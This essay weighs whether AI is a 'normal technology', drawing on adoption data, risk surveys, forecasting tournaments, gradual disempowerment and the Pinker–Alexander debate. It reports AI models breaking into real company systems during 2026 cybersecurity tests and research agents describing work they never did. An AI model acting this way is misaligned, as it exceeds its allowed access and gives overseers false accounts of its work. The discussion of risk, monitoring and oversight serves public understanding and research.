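- **Local and reversible failures.** An exploding boiler killed the people near it, and its owner could install a better one.
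- **Human operators.** People started, directed and stopped the machines.
- **Time to learn from accidents.** Engineers could study one failure before a much larger one became possible.
- **Dependence on human labour.** Owners and governments needed workers, which gave workers some power to bargain.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the same pattern. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is minor, and they compare it to electricity and the internet.

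Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, separate four stages of technological change. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people and firms decide to use the products; and organisations, laws and habits slowly change around them. Most benefits and harms come in the later stages, which move only as fast as institutions change, so AI could improve very quickly while its effects on society stayed gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that a disappointing new model supports their view or that a breakthrough refutes it.

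Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is continuous with earlier technologies is hard to test, but they say recursive self-improvement could overturn it. This means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, but they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. Even the leading case for continuity therefore now depends on how much AI research AI can do, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation that will measure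 progress towards recursive self-improvement.

### How far AI has spread

A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

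Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor already suspected an infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to delay adopting AI.

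All of these figures are more than a year old, some much older, and AI has spread much faster in software. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. An AI developer is not a typical firm, but programmers everywhere can adopt AI without the new buildings that electrification required and that delayed its spread.

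Slow spread also protects people only from harms that come with widespread use. A model that is dangerous in the laboratory could do damage even if few people used it.

### Failures during testing

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI accidents to do most of their harm close to where they happen, as accidents at nuclear power stations do, so governments have a reason to prevent them. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example covers only a handful of companies, and they acknowledge that social media went differently because harms are so hard to trace to a particular product. They also leave out military AI, where the comparison with nuclear weapons is closest.

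In the summer of 2026, AI models caused failures that spread beyond where they began. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

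Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe, and human error contributed to them, as it has to many industrial accidents. But a faulty steam engine could not leave its factory and break into another one. The incidents also happened before the AI systems were released, which counts against the claim that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use.

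Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show it to be zero. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. The incidents partly support this argument, because the companies investigated and the models were not yet running anything vital. Still, three leading developers had built highly capable models that behaved this way, so earlier tests had not eliminated the problem.

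### Operators and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what an AI system can reach than rely on it having good goals. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and adding automatic cut-offs for when something goes wrong. These are sound methods with a long record in other fields, but people have to set them up correctly every time, and they failed to do so in the 2026 tests.

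People still direct AI systems, but they approve fewer of the individual steps. OpenAI found that its agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI says humans remain central.

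Requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes would not necessarily help. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the person tends to approve actions without scrutiny, or that a less careful competitor wins. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Those executives would still formally be in charge, but it is doubtful that they would often overrule the AI.

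The evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons is more reassuring, though dated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports the view that written advice does not overcome a lack of practical skill.

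But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If it had two equal groups and 10 percent of the novices without AI succeeded, about 22 percent of those with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial also tested novices, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Developers have also released much more capable models since mid-2025.

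### The pauses of autumn 2026

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. The company had already announced a two-week pause in some training in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

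On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Optimists can fairly cite these decisions as evidence that developers correct mistakes. OpenAI halted its most valuable work within weeks of the first disclosures, whereas companies kept selling leaded petrol for decades after the first deaths. But firms competing fiercely do not pause work without good reason, so the pauses are also evidence that the developers themselves took the danger seriously.

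The pauses were also short and voluntary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Nobody yet knows whether a company would stop for a year if its rivals kept going.

Public attention to AI safety may not last long enough to force action. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that safety concerns took over the debate about AI in September 2026, as they have at least once a year since 2023. Sinha blames misleading metaphors for much of the panic.

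### Jobs and research

Researchers disagree about whether AI has reduced the demand for workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that at least part of the decline had another cause.

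These findings fit well with the view that AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies, which also hurt particular groups, such as handloom weavers, while total employment held up. The findings are much weaker evidence about the long run, since the number of working horses in Britain kept rising for more than a century after Watt's steam engine patent before it fell.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can learn to do everything people can. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train AI on the recordings. This argument leaves out the years institutions might take to adapt, but if theahura is right, those years would only postpone the outcome.

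AI research is the job that matters most for recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic also reported that code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

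If these figures are roughly right, the change is far faster than anything in the history of steam or electricity. But Anthropic based the 26 percent on ratings from its own models. AI may also contribute less than a quarter of the progress even if it leads a quarter of the work, because the tasks left to humans can slow the rest, as Jones and Tonetti argue for the economy as a whole.

Independent tests show large differences between kinds of research:

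- **Improving a known solution.** Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave agents up to 12 hours on each of 100 research problems, starting from a solution that already worked. The best two beat an established expert solution on 86 and 81 percent of the problems, mostly by adapting or combining known methods.
- **Finding a new training method.** Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could match a technique that human researchers had recently devised. The agents achieved at most 15 percent of its gains.
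- **Following up a scientific paper.** Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 papers on directions proposed by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.
- **Answering an open question.** Kapoor's team gave an AI system six days and $3,000 of computing to work on the questions behind each of two conference papers. The papers' authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Nature Portfolio (2026), in *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently but settled on its hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently.

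AI systems do best on tasks where a computer can score the result. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones, which is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace human researchers. It gives less reason to think that people can keep AI under control, because if agents often report work they have not done, people who rely on AI to do safety research could be badly misled. The results may also soon be out of date. Kapoor's team used Claude Opus 4.8, for example, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

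### Losing influence gradually

People could lose power to AI without any machine seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, fight and pay taxes. The need could fade in this way:

1. Firms and governments replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better, because those that refuse fall behind.
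2. People earn less, so companies have less reason to make what they want, and strikes lose their force.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from AI companies and use machines for policing and defence, so they depend less on citizens' consent.
4. Those who benefit use their money and influence to change laws and culture, which speeds up the replacement.

If people lost their influence and could never regain it, that would be an existential catastrophe. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

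The nearest precedent for a government that does not need its citizens' labour is probably one funded by oil. Such governments need little tax, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government in this position will not necessarily stop serving its citizens.

Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without working. They vote, and democratic governments take care not to offend them. But they live among workers whom the state still needs, and no country has yet tried democracy with hardly any workers.

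Another reply is that AI could give each ordinary person something like a lawyer and a political adviser, which would help people notice what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyal AI systems would be enough, because competition would still reward whoever handed over the most work and decisions to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to change instead of disappearing. Factory workers now supervise machines that do what their predecessors did by hand, and more people could spend their time specifying what AI should do and checking the results. That is plausible as long as people improve the checking. If AI also became better than people at supervision, employers would have little reason to keep paying people for it.

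The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that human institutions cannot run without humans, and that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". In *Science* in 2025, they and two colleagues argued that large AI models are less like intelligent agents than like markets and bureaucracies, which organise information that people produce. The comparison fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits an agent that carries out a project.

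According to labour statistics, even the replacement of workers has barely begun. People would also keep their votes and property for much of the transition, which would give them time to change course. But each step would benefit whoever took it, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

### What has to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to be true for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years. They count a permanent loss of human autonomy as a failure to survive, so gradual disempowerment could qualify. They describe four ways to survive, each with its own difficulty. Earlier technologies provide very different amounts of evidence for each:

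| Way to survive | Main difficulty | Evidence from earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI keeps improving, and companies keep investing in it | Mostly against, since technology has kept advancing |
| **Cultural plateau:** people ban the dangerous research | Each developer gains by continuing while others stop | Mixed. Governments banned CFCs, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal |
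| **Alignment:** powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and people may compete for resources and control | Almost none, because earlier machines had no goals |
| **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Small chances of failure add up over a long time | Some. Inspection made boilers and aircraft safer, but neither could evade an inspector |

Optimists who argue from past progress cannot easily expect technology to keep advancing as it always has and also expect AI to reach a technical plateau before it develops dangerous capabilities. Unless they expect a ban, their case has to depend on alignment or oversight.

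Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail:

chance of destruction = chance that the plateaus fail × chance that alignment then fails × chance that oversight then fails

If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. That chance rises to 66 percent if each layer has a 10 percent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance.

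Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity. To estimate the total risk at below 5 percent, they must also believe alignment or oversight would work at least 75 percent of the time. If they give the plateaus only a 20 percent chance, that figure rises to about 94 percent.

The calculation can check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, but it is not evidence for any of them. The result also depends on how many layers one lists. With six layers that each have a 50 percent chance of working, the risk falls from 6.25 to 1.6 percent. The horizon of several thousand years makes oversight look particularly hopeless, since almost any yearly risk becomes large over that time.

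Accidents could make a ban more likely, just as the Hindenburg disaster helped end the use of passenger airships. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to have this effect if AI clearly caused it and developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused the break-ins of 2026, but they may have been easy to prevent, because correcting the internet connection looked like an adequate fix. Developers improved containment, paused for days or weeks, and then resumed building more powerful models.

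## What experts, forecasters and public critics conclude

Models of AI risk use probabilities that someone has to estimate, and most published figures come from asking people. In the main surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5 to 10 percent. People with excellent records of forecasting other events put it far lower. Both groups know the same history, so they must draw different lessons from it or expect different things of AI.

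### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly lasting and severe way. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

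In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, researchers received one of three versions of the question at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording and the typical answers:

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

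Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the change in wording was enough to double the median. Some of the apparent rise between 2023 and 2024 could therefore also come from wording.

The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it is about existential catastrophe. AI Impacts acknowledges that many respondents may have been thinking of something other than extinction, so headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI "wipes out humanity" overstate the finding.

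Critics have also attacked the sample, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers might have been more willing to answer. But the evidence counts against a large bias of this kind. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

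Selection can greatly affect survey results when people choose to attend an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the topic, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the 2023 researchers.

Alexander uses the survey to answer people who think AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. He adds a list of prominent people who had no such motive or gave it up. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10 and 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. The list is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, but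 it is poor evidence about the size of the risk, because Alexander picked people known for their warnings, much as LeCun picked warnings known for being wrong.

Researchers have since voiced their concern more publicly. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

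### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared experts with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate about events a few months or years ahead. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts. These are the median forecasts for 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a later summary of the AI results by the Forecasting Research Institute:

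| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity dies out from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Humanity dies out because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate for AI, which would still leave it at only a percent or two.

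Even the low figure, a 0.38 percent chance that all 8.3 billion people die, amounts to about 32 million deaths on average. Superforecasters also gave a 9 percent chance to a global catastrophe of some kind this century, so they did not share the view that none will occur.

### Why the two groups disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

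Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. Both gave a chance of about 90 percent that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

Expectations about the next few years also explained surprisingly little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap.

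Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the two groups took their base rates from different reference classes, both made up of real events. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them.

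To move from a 0.12 percent to a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but the worried group had mostly such arguments to offer. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this difference may come from the positions rather than the people holding them, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. That seems right, but it does not make long arguments more reliable.

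Base rates cannot be the whole explanation. The groups also disagreed about AI itself:

- how soon it would far surpass people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society would respond to the danger

The institute did not measure how much each of these contributed, so nobody can say what share of the gap comes from history.

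The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The sceptics put the date when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future at around 2450, and the worried group put it at around 2045. So the sceptics also saw a danger, but mostly thought it was further away.

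### How well the forecasters have done

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| What AI achieved | Chance the experts gave | Chance the superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
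| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better partly because they expected fast progress in general. They were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The sceptics' assumption of slow change is therefore a sensible default, but AI has been a clear exception.

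AI researchers have underestimated their own field as well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median forecast in the 2024 AI Impacts survey was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He also finds that, over the past 18 months, superforecasters have predicted progress that was too slow on most measures of AI, while company leaders have predicted progress that was slightly too fast. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total output and employment so far, which fits the slow spread of earlier technologies.

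The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2047, both assuming it happens this century. On this question, at least, superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do.

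In a further round in May and June 2026, both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harm event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The threshold for such an event is much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity, which the institute asked about separately.

The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which weakens one reason for their low estimates of risk, that there will be plenty of time to respond. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would want to harm people or be able to kill everyone. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of extinction risk.

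### What a probability of extinction means

We can usually check forecasters by counting how often the events they forecast happen. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of 100 events, about ten should happen. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. Survival would also give little evidence about which forecast was better, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. Humanity is only 1.03 times as likely to survive to 2100 if the risk of extinction is 0.4 percent as it is if the risk is 3 percent.

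The way a question is asked can also change people's estimates. In one experiment during the tournament project, the institute gave members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that researchers who meant "almost zero" would have written 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. That is a fair defense of the researchers' estimates, but the experiment is a good reason to give little weight to the public's.

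Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures for p(doom) sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody has measured them, but a claim that the risk is negligible has no better data behind it. Governments and companies have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not they put a number on it. Shendruk also repeats the Anthropic researcher's claim with a deadline of 2030, although the researcher wrote "within the next decade".

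Such figures are therefore best read as reports of how worried informed people are. They show that not everyone who understands AI considers it safe, but they cannot be used to determine whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander publicly argued over many of these points in autumn 2026. The dispute goes back to Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which documents improvements in health, wealth and safety. In its chapter on existential threats, Pinker argued that people have long tended to predict technological doom, and that those who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

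On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport. He also said that bets should be about predictions people can verify. Alexander replied in October, and Pinker answered at length in November.

**Intelligence.** Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually,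 but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability. He also cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which animals that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and says the same is true of AI models.

Alexander is more convincing about ability, because a system can be more capable than the people trying to control it without being good at everything or knowing everything. Pinker's point about experiments is still important, because the need to run them limits how fast even a brilliant system could develop a new drug or weapon. AI agents' uneven results in research also fit his description of intelligence better than they fit a single scale.

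Pinker is right that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. The usual reply is that money, computers or freedom from interference could be useful to an AI system with almost any goal, so it might seek them without valuing power for its own sake. Anthropic's account of the 2026 break-ins describes a problem less dramatic than either kind of power-seeking, in which models did damage by recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks.

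**Past predictions.** In a 2018 chapter, Pinker cited failed prophecies, such as the fear that computers would cause chaos at the start of 2000, as a reason to doubt new ones. That argument is open to the survivorship objection, and programmers had spent years fixing the date problem. Alexander points to Pinker's own failed predictions about AI. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome mistakes in simple arithmetic, and in 2023 he wrote of ChatGPT, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The models soon improved a great deal. This is a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but not his doubts about extinction, which nobody has tested.

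In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discusses *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. It has an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027 is only weeks away, but the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute that ending. Todd reports that events so far have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* forecast. That record covers growth in AI's abilities and company revenue, and does not make the ending more likely to be right.

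Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, according to a betting market. The comparison shows how large Alexander's figure is, but traders can draw on many past nominations and lose money if they are wrong, whereas nobody could make money by correctly betting on human extinction.

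Alexander had defended this use of probability in a 2024 blog post, arguing that a percentage is a clear way to say how sure you are, and that words such as "unlikely" express the same guess more vaguely. That is a reasonable defence of giving a number, but it does not show that the number is accurate, and Alexander's own range is wide.

They agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers, though he thinks talk of doom may be counterproductive. Both value bets, and both think live debates are a bad way to find the truth. Judging by the institute's 22 participants, however, bets on the next few years would probably not resolve their dispute.

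### History or AI

Some of these disagreements are about how to read the past, and others are about a technology that people can still investigate:

| Disagreement | Subject | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do failed prophecies make new warnings less credible? | History | A fair sample of past warnings, which nobody has yet assembled |
| Does the world usually change slowly enough for people to respond? | History | Little, since both sides accept the main facts and differ over which cases to count |
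| Is the arrival of a more intelligent species a good comparison? | Both | Evidence on whether AI systems compete with people and resist correction |
| How soon will AI far surpass people? | AI | Tests of new models |
| Will AI systems pursue harmful goals? | AI | Experiments, and investigations of incidents |
| Could an AI kill everyone or take permanent control? | AI | Studies of particular weapons and defences, though never a full test |

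New evidence about AI may still affect the two sides differently. In the institute's study, the sceptics said they would respond most to the development of lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. A convincing success in alignment could therefore mainly reassure the worried group, while a frightening demonstration could mainly alarm the sceptics.
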